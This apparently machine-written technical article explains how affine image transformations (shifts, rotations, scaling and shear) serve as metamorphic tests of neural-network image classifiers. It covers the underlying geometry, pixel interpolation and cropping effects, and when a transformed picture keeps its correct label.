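# Affine image transformations as tests of neural networks, and what they show about shape bias

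## How can altered pictures test an image recogniser?

An image recogniser is a program that takes a picture and returns a description of it, usually a single label such as "dog" or "ship". Nearly all current recognisers are neural networks, programs that follow few hand-written rules and depend instead on a very large set of numbers learned from example pictures. It is therefore hard to tell from the code whether a recogniser works. A common test is to alter a picture while keeping its subject recognisable, then check whether the recogniser gives the same answer. Standard alterations include shifting, turning, resizing and slanting the picture. All four are affine transformations, maps of the plane that multiply each point's coordinates by an invertible 2-by-2 matrix and add a fixed shift.

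### From a grid of numbers to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255. A colour photograph 800 pixels wide and 600 high has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 1.44 million in all. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each possible label, then outputs the label with the highest score.

The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The picture has four pixels, 56 and 231 in the top row and 24 and 2 in the bottom row, and the possible labels are cat, dog and ship. To score each label, the classifier multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. It then picks the label with the highest score. The dog score is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9, far above the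 other two, so the answer is "dog". If we turn the picture a quarter turn clockwise, the rows become 24, 56 and 2, 231. The four numbers are the same, but each is now multiplied by a different weight. The dog score drops to 116.2, and the answer changes to "cat" because the brightest pixel is now multiplied by the largest cat weight, which raises the cat score from −96.8 to 440.1.

Comparing pictures pixel by pixel is no better. The same lecture shows a portrait next to three altered copies, one partly covered, one tinted and one shifted by a single pixel. All three copies are the same pixel distance from the original.

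A convolutional neural network is designed to handle part of this problem. Its first layer holds a set of small filters, each a block of weights covering perhaps 5 by 5 pixels in three colours. The network slides each filter across the picture, and at every position it multiplies the 75 numbers underneath by the 75 weights and adds up the products. On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, this yields a grid of 28 by 28 sums, which are large wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern. Later layers apply filters to the grids from earlier layers, so their numbers depend on wider areas of the picture. According to *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), first-layer filters often end up responding to edges at particular angles, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Pooling layers shrink the grids, for instance by keeping only the largest number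 in each 2-by-2 block, which makes the network less sensitive to small shifts. A final stage turns what remains into scores. Because each filter is the same everywhere, an object that moves across the picture produces the same responses in a new place. This does not work for rotation, because a filter tuned to upright edges responds weakly to the same edge lying on its side.

The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts a picture into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. The network flattens each patch into a list of numbers, multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also adds one extra vector, the class token, to the sequence. A stack of layers then uses self-attention to update each vector with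 a weighted mixture of all the others, near and far alike. After the last layer, the scoring stage reads only the class token. Very little of this design encodes two-dimensional space. The position vectors carry no information at the start of training about where the patches lie, so the network has to learn every spatial relation from examples. When a picture shifts by five pixels, a convolutional filter's output shifts with it, but a transformer gets different pixels in every patch. More training data can make up for this. Trained on the 1.3 million pictures of ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, the paper's models scored a few points below comparable convolutional networks, but with 14 to 300 million pictures they matched or beat them.

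Transformers have since taken over much of the field, a change that Li and colleagues date to 2021 and that *ViT-5* (2026) also describes. Models that handle both pictures and text often place a vision transformer in front of the language model. Some, such as Gemma 4, have no separate vision network and project patches of 14 by 14 pixels directly into the language model (*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, 2026). The testing literature still includes work on older designs. *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2022) used ten deep neural networks (DNNs), all of them convolutional.

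### Testing without an answer key

Any test needs a way to decide whether an output is right, which software engineers call a test oracle. Often none is available. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, explains that without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge each output. The standard test collections for image recognisers come with labels that people attached, but a tester who produces a hundred thousand new pictures has no labels for them, and getting them takes time and money.

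Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test a program when the correct output is unknown. The tester runs the program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. The rule linking the two runs is called a metamorphic relation. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that computes sines. Suppose it returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people can tell by looking whether that is correct. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester also runs the program on π − 12 and compares the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tester knows the program has a fault without knowing the true value of either sine.

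The relation need not require identical outputs. Chen and colleagues considered a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way links. Swapping the start and the end may change the route but must not change its length. Segura and colleagues cite a search engine, where adding a keyword should never produce more results. A search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the relation held. For a program that looks for lesions in a medical picture I, *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the relation detect(I) ⊆ detect(I′), which means that the program must still find everything it found in I after a separate region is added to make I′.

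In the picture version of the sine test, testers start with a photograph that the program labels "dog", called the seed image, and rotate it by ten degrees. No person has labelled the rotated copy, but a dog turned by ten degrees is still a dog, so the program must still label it "dog". If the program labels the copy "cat", at least one of the two labels is wrong.

Testers check a network's answer on an altered picture in two slightly different ways. Yuan and colleagues compare it with the network's answer on the original, which works on any photograph. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) starts from labelled pictures and compares the answer on the altered copy with the original's true label. Its robustness score is the fraction of pictures that the network still gets right after the alteration. A network that calls a husky a wolf both before and after a rotation passes the first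 check but fails the second.

A network can label both the original and the altered picture correctly and still be faulty. Yuan and colleagues found a network that labelled a photograph "hummingbird" both before and after they rotated it by 90 degrees. They then traced which regions supported the answer, and found that these were the bird's head and body in the original but a flower with a similar outline in the rotated copy. When there are only two labels, a network that picks at random will also be right half the time. Passing a metamorphic test is therefore fairly weak evidence that a network is sound.

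Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing one, provided that the relation being tested is true. The analogy with sines is weaker here because the sine identity is a theorem, while the claim that a rotated dog is still a dog depends on how people judge pictures. No theorem sets the limits of that claim.

### What should stay the same, and what should move

A semantics-preserving mutation is a change to an input that leaves the correct answer unchanged for a human judge. In the words of Yuan and colleagues, "a cat is still a cat". Whether a change qualifies depends on its size as well as its kind. De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, point out that a wrong answer cannot count against the model if the alteration destroyed the category. An alteration too weak to change anything gives only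 trivial tests. Testers therefore work with bounded ranges. Arif and colleagues grade alterations by severity, and their mildest rotation level covers anything up to 10 degrees. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019), in *DeepEvolution*, set their ranges by hand and applied only one affine transformation to each picture, because combining several makes a meaningless result more likely.

The requirement that the label stay the same is a case of invariance, which means that the output does not change when the input does. If f is the program and T the transformation, then f(T(x)) = f(x). Equivariance means that the output changes in a corresponding way, so that f(T(x)) = T(f(x)), where the T on the right acts on the output. Course slides from the University of Pennsylvania illustrate both with a shifted picture of a cat. A classifier should be invariant, because the category does not depend on the cat's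 position. An object detector also reports that position, so that part of its output should be equivariant and shift with the picture.

A convolutional layer is equivariant under shifts, apart from effects at the picture's edge, which means that shifting and then filtering gives the same grid as filtering and then shifting.

When a picture is slightly rescaled, an object detector should give the same labels, but the boxes around the objects should shrink or grow with the picture. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) write in *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* that the detector should give the same output, which is right only for the labels. A test that required identical boxes would report faults in a detector that was working correctly.

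A network that turns a view of the road into a steering angle is even harder to test. *DeepTest* (2017), an early testing tool, was designed for networks of this kind. Fog should not change the correct angle, at least if the road is still visible. But shifting the picture sideways roughly reproduces what the camera would record if the car had drifted in its lane, so the correct angle may well change. Mirroring the picture should reverse the angle's sign. The tester therefore has to work out separately how each alteration should affect the angle.

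### Affine changes among other mutations

In software engineering, "mutation" also means planting artificial faults in a program to see how many of them the existing tests catch. The share caught, called the mutation score, measures how good the tests are. "DNN mutation testing" applies this to neural networks, with faults planted in the training program or in the trained network. A single study can use both this kind of mutation and altered pictures. In *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, ur Rehman and Izurieta planted faults in two programs that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays to measure how good their seven metamorphic relations were. The relations exposed 85.71% of the faults.

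Adversarial noise is a pattern of pixel changes too small for a viewer to see, which an attacker computes, usually from the network's own gradients, to force a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from mutation because it is used to find the worst case an attacker could cause, whereas mutations imitate the variety of ordinary use. Yuan and colleagues list it as a family of mutations. There is good reason to separate them. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (2023) argues that small distortions and natural transformations need different treatment in testing because they have different mathematical properties, even though both leave human judgement unchanged. Faint noise keeps every pixel value close to the original, while a shift of a few pixels can greatly change the values along every sharp edge, even though the viewer hardly notices.

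The mutations that testers use most differ in which part of the picture they touch.

| Family | Operation on the picture | Typical results |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level | Add a constant to every value, or multiply every value by one | Brighter, darker, more or less contrast |
| Blur | Replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours | Loss of fine detail |
| Affine | Move pixels to new positions by a matrix and a shift | Translation, rotation, scaling, shear |
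| Weather | Add simulated rain, fog, snow or cloud | The same scene in bad weather |
| Style | Keep the layout, replace colours and surface patterns | A photograph redrawn as a painting |

De Silva and colleagues made finer divisions, reviewing 56 papers from 2020 to 2025 and sorting 50 techniques into ten categories, including several that rely on generative models. When they tried the techniques on image search systems, at one strength each, simulated weather was one of the two that caused the most trouble while keeping the pictures realistic. Affine mutations are attractive because they give the tester control. The tester picks an angle or a distance and knows exactly what happened to every pixel. Testers don't have that knowledge when a generative model repaints a picture, and Wang and colleagues note that they then need extra measurements to check that the result is still valid.

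Yuan and colleagues justify using affine transformations on the grounds that they preserve collinearity, meaning that points on a straight line stay on a straight line, and so keep the meaning of the objects in the picture. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) also lists translation, scaling and rotation as tests of shape bias, the tendency to classify by shape when shape and texture disagree.

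## What do translation, rotation, scaling and shearing preserve?

As Yuan, Pang and Wang correctly state, affine transformations keep straight lines straight, which takes only a little algebra to prove. But this property is weak, because a transformation can keep every line straight and still flatten a square into a sliver. Perspective transformations, which are not all affine, also keep lines straight. On a grid of pixels, the theorem holds only approximately, because the moved points rarely land on whole-number positions.

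### The formula and its matrices

Let p be a point in the picture with coordinates (x, y), counted from the picture's centre. An affine transformation moves it to

p' = Ap + b

where A is an invertible 2-by-2 matrix and b = (tx, ty) is a fixed shift. Written out in full, this is

x' = a₁₁x + a₁₂y + tx

y' = a₂₁x + a₂₂y + ty

Each standard transformation is a particular choice of these six numbers. In the table, a semicolon separates the top row of the matrix from the bottom row.

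| Transformation | A | b | Effect on a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | [1 0; 0 1] | (tx, ty) | x' = x + tx, y' = y + ty |
| Rotation by θ | [cos θ −sin θ; sin θ cos θ] | 0 | x' = x cos θ − y sin θ, y' = x sin θ + y cos θ |
| Uniform scaling | [s 0; 0 s] | 0 | x' = sx, y' = sy |
| Unequal scaling | [r 0; 0 s] | 0 | x' = rx, y' = sy |
| Horizontal shear | [1 k; 0 1] | 0 | x' = x + ky, y' = y |

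Knowing where one point goes gives two equations. Three points and their destinations therefore determine all six numbers, provided that neither the original points nor their destinations lie on a single line. The destinations can otherwise be anywhere, so an affine transformation can turn any triangle into any other.

"Invertible" means that another matrix can undo A, so no two points land in the same place. Wang and colleagues mistakenly give translation as A = 0 with b = (tx, ty). The formula then reads p' = b for every p, and the whole image collapses onto one point. A should be the identity matrix, [1 0; 0 1], which leaves p where it is so that b can shift it. The error probably didn't reach their experiments, because anyone who ran the printed formula would see a single dot. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built DeepTest, print the correct matrix in a 2-by-3 layout, with A in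 the first two columns and b in the third.

### Straight lines, parallels and areas

Take two different points p and q. Every point on the line through them has the form (1 − t)p + tq for some number t. Setting t = 0 gives p, t = 1 gives q and t = 0.5 gives the midpoint, while values below 0 or above 1 give the rest of the line. Now apply the transformation to such a point:

A((1 − t)p + tq) + b = (1 − t)(Ap + b) + t(Aq + b) = (1 − t)p' + tq'

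Since (1 − t) and t add up to 1, the b on the left equals (1 − t)b + tb on the right. The result is a point on the line through p' and q', so collinear points stay collinear. Because A is invertible, p' and q' are different points, so the line does not collapse to a single point.

Because the same value of t appears on both sides, these transformations preserve relative position along a line as well as straightness. A point one third of the way from p to q ends up one third of the way from p' to q'. Midpoints stay midpoints, and a row of evenly spaced fence posts stays evenly spaced, although the spacing may change.

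Affine transformations keep parallel lines parallel. If p and q are two points on a line, the line has direction d = q − p. The transformation x' = Ax + b changes this direction to q' − p' = Ad, because b cancels. Any parallel line has a direction cd, for some number c, which becomes cAd. This is a multiple of Ad, so the lines are still parallel. Parallel segments also grow or shrink by the same factor. For example, if one side of a sign is twice as long as a stripe parallel to it, it will still be twice as long after the transformation.

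An affine transformation multiplies every area by |det A|, the absolute value of its matrix's determinant. The unit square has sides (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the transformation turns into (a₁₁, a₂₁) and (a₁₂, a₂₂). The parallelogram between them has area |a₁₁a₂₂ − a₁₂a₂₁|, which is |det A|. Small squares anywhere in the picture change by the same factor, and so does any figure, because we can fill it as closely as we like with small squares. Two objects in a picture therefore keep their relative areas. If the determinant is negative, the transformation also mirrors the picture.

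The determinant is 1 for a horizontal shear and also for a rotation, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The table in Tian and colleagues' paper also allows shearing in both directions at once, with the matrix [1 sx; sy 1]. Its determinant is 1 − sx·sy, which is zero when both factors are 1, so the image collapses onto a line. They always set sy to 0 in their experiments.

### Lengths, angles and shape

Lengths and angles do not follow from straightness, and here the transformations differ.

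| Transformation | Lengths | Angles | Areas | Parallels and ratios along a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | same | same | same | same |
| Rotation | same | same | same | same |
| Uniform scaling by s | all multiplied by s | same | multiplied by s² | same |
| Unequal scaling by r and s | change, depending on direction | change in general | multiplied by rs | same |
| Shear | change, depending on direction | change in general | same | same |

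A translation moves every point by the same amount, so it changes only position. A rotation preserves each point's distance from the centre, because (x cos θ − y sin θ)² + (x sin θ + y cos θ)² multiplies out to x² + y². Applying A to the difference between two points gives the difference between their images, so the distance between any two points also stays the same. Angles stay the same too, since the side lengths of a triangle determine its angles. Uniform scaling multiplies all three sides by the same number, so it also preserves angles.

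The words "in general" in the last two rows allow for special cases. Stretching a picture sideways keeps the corners of an upright rectangle square but changes the angle between its diagonals. A horizontal shear preserves horizontal lengths but changes nearly everything else.

For example, a shear with k = 0.5 moves each point (x, y) to (x + 0.5y, y). If we apply it to a right-angled triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), the first two corners do not move because they lie on the line y = 0. The third moves sideways to (1.5, 3).

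The shear leaves the triangle's base at 4 and its height at 3, so the area is still 6. The midpoint of the hypotenuse moves from (2, 1.5) to (2.75, 1.5), which is halfway between the side's new endpoints, (4, 0) and (1.5, 3). But the right angle at the origin becomes 63.4 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 3/1.5. The side lengths change from 3, 4 and 5 to about 3.35, 4 and 3.91, so the old hypotenuse is no longer the longest side.

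A shear can be broken down into scaling and rotation. The textbook chapter *Projective Geometry and Transformations of 2D* explains that every matrix A amounts to a stretch by two factors in two perpendicular directions, followed by a rotation (and a reflection, if A mirrors the picture). For the shear in the example, the factors are 1.28 and 0.78. It lengthens the picture by 28% along a slanted direction, shortens it by 22% at right angles to that, and rotates the result by 14 degrees. The area did not change because the product of the two factors is 1. Affine transformations add only unequal scaling to translation, rotation and uniform scaling.

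Whether the triangle still has the same shape depends on what "shape" means. *Statistical Shape Analysis*, a textbook that follows the statistician David Kendall, defines shape as all the geometrical information that remains once we remove the effects of location, scale and rotation. *Mixture of Geodesic Factor Analyzers on Riemannian Homogeneous Spaces* (2026) applies this definition to outlines. It represents an outline by a fixed number of points, removes their common position, divides by their overall size, and counts all rotated copies as the same shape.

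By this definition, translation, rotation and uniform scaling preserve shape, because they change only location, orientation and size, which Kendall disregards. Shear changes shape: it can turn a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 into one with sides 3.35, 3.91 and 4, which no combination of translation, rotation and uniform scaling can do. Unequal scaling also changes shape, for instance when it turns a circle into an ellipse.

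Testers need different arguments for rotation and shearing. Rotating a picture of a dog preserves the shape of its outline in the strict sense, so they don't need to appeal to collinearity. Shearing the picture keeps straight lines straight but changes the shape of the outline. A mildly sheared picture may well still be a good picture of a dog, but we can't determine that from the geometry.

Shear does preserve shape under a looser definition that mathematicians also study, called "affine shape", which disregards everything that an affine transformation can alter. Under this definition, all triangles have the same shape, as do all parallelograms, and a circle has the same shape as even a very thin ellipse. A recogniser that used only affine shape could not tell a square tile from a long plank.

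### Perspective and changes of camera view

Photograph a tall building from the pavement and its vertical edges lean towards each other. Each edge is still straight. The transformation from the flat front of the building to its picture is

x' = (h₁₁x + h₁₂y + h₁₃) / (h₃₁x + h₃₂y + h₃₃)

y' = (h₂₁x + h₂₂y + h₂₃) / (h₃₁x + h₃₂y + h₃₃)

If h₃₁ and h₃₂ are both zero, the denominator is constant and the transformation is affine. Otherwise the denominator varies across the surface, making near parts larger and far parts smaller.

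*Projective Geometry and Transformations of 2D* has a short proof that these maps preserve collinearity. Write a point as the column X = (x, y, 1) and the line ax + by + c = 0 as the row L = (a, b, c). The point lies on the line exactly when LX = 0. A perspective map multiplies X by an invertible 3-by-3 matrix H and then divides by the last entry. For any point on the line, (LH⁻¹)(HX) = LX = 0, so the moved points all lie on the line LH⁻¹. The division doesn't change this, because zero divided by any nonzero number is still zero.

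The chapter also states the converse, which is much harder to prove. Once we add points at infinity to the plane, every invertible map that takes lines to lines is a perspective transformation. Affine transformations are the perspective transformations that also keep parallel lines parallel.

Perspective maps also change the ratios of distances along a line. For example, the map x' = x/(1 + 0.5x) sends the points 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 0.67 and 1, so the midpoint is no longer in the middle. The lecture notes *Generalities* compare affine and perspective maps by how many points on a line are needed to form a quantity that stays constant. Affine maps need three, because they preserve the ratio of the distances between them. Perspective maps need four, A, B, C and D, and preserve their cross ratio, (AC × BD)/(BC × AD). The cross ratio of the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 4/3. The map above sends them to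 0, 0.67, 1 and 1.2, and their cross ratio is still 4/3.

Tian and colleagues use affine transformations to imitate different camera positions and moving objects. This is only an approximation, because a real change of camera position produces perspective. Yu and Morel (2011), in *ASIFT*, a method for matching photographs taken from different angles, explain that any smooth distortion looks affine over a small enough area. They give the example of a Renaissance painting by Paolo Uccello in which the whole paved floor is a trapezium but each tile is almost a parallelogram. The approximation also holds for a whole surface if the camera is far away.

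Under these conditions, the matrix A can be read as a camera position. Apart from mirror images, any affine change combines a zoom, a spin of the camera and a tilt. The tilt is t = 1/|cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the camera's line of sight and the perpendicular to the surface. At 60 degrees, t is 2 and the surface looks half as wide as it does from the front. At 80 degrees, t is 5.8. Two slanted views can differ from each other much more than either differs from the frontal view. If one view squeezes the picture sixfold horizontally and another squeezes it sixfold vertically, the tilt between them is 36.

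We can use this to judge how strong a shear is. The shear in the triangle example had stretch factors of 1.28 and 0.78, so its tilt is 1.64, which corresponds to a change of viewpoint of about 52 degrees. The strongest shear in Tian and colleagues' tests, with k = −1, corresponds to almost 68 degrees. A moderate slant in a picture can therefore match a larger change of viewpoint than most people would guess.

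Shearing an image can match a change of viewpoint only if the scene is flat. If we walk 52 degrees around a dog, we see more of one flank and lose sight of the other. Shearing a photograph of the dog reveals nothing new, and the result looks like the photograph hanging on a wall, seen from the side. Rotation and uniform scaling match camera changes for any scene, solid or flat. A camera that rolls about its line of sight records a rotated picture, and zooming the lens scales the picture uniformly. Moving the camera sideways does not quite produce a translation, because nearby objects shift more than distant ones.

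### What happens on the pixel grid

All of this applies to points with exact coordinates. A digital picture has colour values only at whole-number positions, so after a transformation the computer has to calculate new values for the same grid.

The matrix acts on the positions of the pixels, not on their values. Tian and colleagues wrongly write that we transform an image matrix I by computing the dot product of I and M, where M is the 2-by-3 matrix described above. For a picture of ordinary size this product does not exist, because a matrix with 640 columns cannot multiply one with two rows. Where the sizes do fit, the result is meaningless. The Stanford lecture's four-pixel picture had 56 and 231 in the top row and 24 and 2 in the bottom row. A quarter turn has the matrix [0 −1; 1 0], and multiplying the pixel values by it gives −24 and −2 above 56 and 231, so two pixels have negative brightness.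 A real quarter turn only moves the four values to new places. The error did not affect the pictures that Tian and colleagues tested with, because they produced them with OpenCV, a widely used open-source image library that handles positions correctly.

The obvious way to transform a picture is to compute where each original pixel goes and write its value there. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) describes the operation this way, with interpolation for positions that are not whole numbers. Without interpolation, the method leaves holes. If we double the width of a picture, columns 0, 1, 2 and 3 go to columns 0, 2, 4 and 6, and nothing lands on columns 1, 3 and 5. If we shrink it, several pixels land on the same place.

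OpenCV works in the opposite direction to avoid such artefacts. For every pixel p' of the new picture, it computes the pixel's position in the original, p = A⁻¹(p' − b), and takes the value from there. OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations* calls this the "donor" pixel. Every new pixel gets exactly one value, so there can be no holes inside the picture. The need to compute A⁻¹ is also a practical reason why A must be invertible.

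The donor position is usually not a whole number either. Suppose we rotate a picture by 10 degrees about its centre and want the new value at (10, 4). Turning this point back by 10 degrees gives

x = 10 cos 10° + 4 sin 10° = 10.54

y = −10 sin 10° + 4 cos 10° = 2.20

The four nearest pixels are (10, 2), (11, 2), (10, 3) and (11, 3). Say that their brightness values are 200, 100, 180 and 40. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest one, (11, 2), so the new value is 100. Bilinear interpolation mixes all four and gives more weight to those that are closer. The donor position is 0.54 of the way from column 10 to column 11 and 0.20 of the way from row 2 to row 3, so the weights are 0.46 × 0.80, 0.54 × 0.80, 0.46 × 0.20 and 0.54 × 0.20. The new value is

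0.368 × 200 + 0.432 × 100 + 0.092 × 180 + 0.108 × 40 = 137.7

which rounds to 138. The two methods differ by 38 brightness levels out of 255, for the same pixel and the same rotation. "Rotated by 10 degrees" is thus an incomplete description of a test picture. OpenCV also has cubic and Lanczos interpolation, which draw on more pixels. Its affine function uses bilinear interpolation unless the programmer asks for something else, as we can see from the function declarations in the documentation of EstervQrCode, a software project that includes a copy of them.

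A shear keeps a straight line straight, but a pixel grid can only approximate the result. For example, the shear x' = x + 0.1y should give a slight slant to a white vertical line, one pixel wide, in column 0 of a black picture. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, rows 0 to 4 stay where they are, rows 6 to 14 move by one pixel and rows 16 to 24 by two, so the line becomes a staircase. In row 3 the line should be at x = 0.3, so bilinear interpolation puts 70% of the brightness in column 0 and 30% in column 1. The line is in the right place on average, but it is now two pixels wide and each pixel is dimmer. These changes matter little for a large object in a sharp photograph, but they can matter in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, where a leg or a wing may be only two pixels across.

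Shifts by a whole number of pixels, quarter turns of a square picture and reflections avoid the problem entirely because they only rearrange the existing pixel values.

Shrinking does a different kind of damage, called aliasing, in which fine patterns turn into coarse ones that were never in the picture. If a picture has alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, halving its width by keeping every second column gives solid black, or solid white if the stripes start one pixel further to the right. The correct result is an even grey. Bilinear interpolation does not help with stronger shrinking, because at a quarter of the original width it uses at most two of every four columns.

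Blurring a picture before sampling it reduces the false patterns that shrinking can create. To compress a picture by a factor t in one direction, Yu and Morel first blur it in that direction with a Gaussian filter, which takes a weighted average over neighbouring pixels. The filter's standard deviation is 0.8√(t² − 1) pixels, or about 1.4 pixels for t = 2. Some networks also blur their internal grids of values at the layers that shrink them. A tester who skips the blur may blame the network for a pattern that the shrinking created.

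### Empty corners and cropped edges

A rotated square no longer fits its frame. If the frame stays the same size, its corners have no donor pixels, while the corners of the original picture stick out and disappear. For a rotation by θ, up to a quarter turn, the empty share of the frame is

1 − 2/(1 + sin θ + cos θ)

which is 7.3% at 10 degrees and 15.5% at 30 degrees. The same amount of the original is cut off. A shear with k = 0.5 about the centre leaves 12.5% empty. Halving the size of the picture leaves 75% empty, and doubling it crops away 75% of the content, which could easily include the head of the dog.

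Any program that transforms images this way has to fill the gaps, and OpenCV's documentation lists these "non-existing pixels" among the main problems to solve. By default, its affine function fills them with a constant value, normally black. Other common choices are to repeat the edge pixels or to reflect the picture at its border. These look less artificial but add content that the camera never recorded. Cropping the picture to the part with real content avoids both problems but loses more of the scene.

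Rotating a photograph therefore changes several things at once. The object turns, the pixels blur slightly, four black wedges with sharp diagonal edges appear, and part of the background is lost. If a network fails on the rotated photograph, any of these changes could be the cause. One way to separate them is to paste the same black wedges onto the upright photograph and run the network again. If it still fails, the object's rotation is not needed to explain the error.

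### Combining transformations

Suppose that we apply one affine transformation, with A₁ and b₁, and then another, with A₂ and b₂. The result is

p'' = A₂(A₁p + b₁) + b₂ = A₂A₁p + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

Applying one affine transformation after another gives another affine transformation, so everything proved above still holds after any number of steps. The order matters, though. For example, a quarter turn about the origin followed by a shift of 5 to the right moves the point (10, 0) to (0, 10) and then to (5, 10). Shifting first moves it to (15, 0) and then to (0, 15).

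We can use the same rule to rotate a picture about a point other than the origin. To turn it about its centre c, we set the shift to b = c − Ac. Many programs count coordinates from a corner of the picture, so the rotation matrix alone turns the picture about that corner. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a turn of 10 degrees about the corner moves the centre by almost 28 pixels, so a tester who wanted a pure rotation also gets a sizeable shift.

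On the pixel grid, the result also depends on how many times the computer interpolates. Shifting the row 0, 0, 255, 0, 0 right by one pixel gives exactly 0, 0, 0, 255, 0. Shifting it by half a pixel twice, with bilinear interpolation, gives first 0, 0, 127.5, 127.5, 0 and then 0, 0, 63.75, 127.5, 63.75. The two routes are mathematically the same transformation, but the second spreads one bright pixel over three. For the same reason, turning a picture by 10 degrees and back again does not restore the original. A tester can avoid most of this blur by multiplying the matrices first and interpolating only once. DeepTest's search for new test pictures instead applies transformations to pictures that it has already transformed, so every extra rotation or shear adds some unintended blur.

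## When does a transformed picture keep its correct label?

Yuan and colleagues reason that affine transformations preserve collinearity, "thereby retaining correct semantics of objects after mutation". Transformed pictures often do keep their correct labels, but preserving collinearity doesn't guarantee it. A picture keeps its correct label if the change is small enough for its class and the task, and we need evidence about people to know how small that is.

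### From straight lines to meaning

Affine transformations preserve collinearity however large they are, but this does not guarantee that a picture keeps its correct label. A half turn changes a printed 6 into a 9, and a 45-degree turn changes a plus sign into a multiplication sign. An arrow pointing left can end up pointing right, and a sheared square is no longer a square. If a photograph is shrunk until the cat in it covers two pixels, the cat can no longer be recognized.

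A transformation doesn't have to keep lines straight to preserve the label, either. A cat is still a cat when it curls up, and people still recognise a building when a wide-angle lens curves its edges. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) presents DeepWalk, a testing tool that uses a generative model to change what the subject of a photograph is doing, for example by making a standing Border Collie lie down. No affine transformation could turn the first picture into the second, but both show a Border Collie.

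Yuan and colleagues also give a better condition in the same paper that mentions collinearity. They write that mutations generally keep an image's meaning "with carefully chosen parameters". Affine transformations preserve collinearity whatever the parameters, so it can't be used to decide which parameters are suitable. Yuan and colleagues took their own settings from five earlier papers and applied only one change to each seed image.

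Whether a transformed picture keeps its correct label depends on how much change its class tolerates. Let h(x) be the label that a competent person gives to picture x. A transformation T is safe for a class if h(T(x)) = h(x) for almost every picture x in that class. For example, a half turn leaves the digits 0 and 8 unchanged, swaps 6 and 9, and turns 4 into a shape that isn't a digit. The correct label also depends on which other labels are available. If a program only has to tell 6 from 0, the correct label for an upside-down 6 is still 6.

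### The same change in different tasks

Whether a transformed picture keeps its correct label depends on the task. Slanted type is upright type after a horizontal shear, often of about 10 degrees (k = 0.18), which readers hardly notice. But a quarter turn changes N into Z, and a half turn changes b into q. A program that checks whether floor tiles are square should give the same answer after any rotation, but a 10-degree shear should make a square tile fail the check because the tile is no longer square.

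In medical pictures, the correct label can depend on orientation and size. Mirroring a chest X-ray doesn't change whether it shows pneumonia, but it does change which lung appears to have it. It also makes the heart appear on the wrong side of the chest, which is a rare condition. Enlarging a photograph of a dog by 20% wouldn't change its label, but enlarging a scan by that much can. If the program measures in pixels, a 7-millimetre lung nodule would measure 8.4 millimetres, and doctors often treat nodules above 8 millimetres as more suspicious.

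A network that steers a car must respond to sideways shifts in the picture, because they look like drift in the lane. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA trained a convolutional network on recordings of people driving. Such recordings rarely show a driver recovering from a mistake, so the team added views from off-centre positions and wrong directions. Two of the shifts came from cameras to the left and right of the central one, and the team produced the other shifts and all the rotations by computing a change of viewpoint. For each altered view, they replaced the driver's steering command with one that would bring the car back to the right position and direction in two seconds.

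We can estimate how much the correct answer changes. Suppose a car is moving at 20 metres per second on a straight road, pointing along the lane but half a metre off-centre, and returns to the centre in two seconds, or 40 metres. If it steers towards the centre for the first 20 metres and away from it for the last 20, each arc has to move it sideways by 0.25 metres, which takes a turning radius of 20²/(2 × 0.25) = 800 metres. The network's output is 1 divided by the turning radius, so the correct answer for the shifted view is about 1/800 instead of 0. A metamorphic relation that required the same output for both views would fail a network that steered correctly and pass one that ignored its position in the lane.

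Bojarski and colleagues drew the shifts and rotations from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation they had measured in human drivers. They also stated that their computed viewpoints distort cars, poles and trees, because the method treats everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away.

Other researchers avoided having to work out new labels. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) varied the contrast, brightness, blur and noise of its training pictures but left out shifts and rotations, because the correct commands can change under them. When Yuan and colleagues altered road scenes with DeepWalk, they ran three networks on each altered scene and looked for disagreement instead of computing the new steering angle. Disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong even when the right angle is unknown, but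 this test misses any mistake that all three share.

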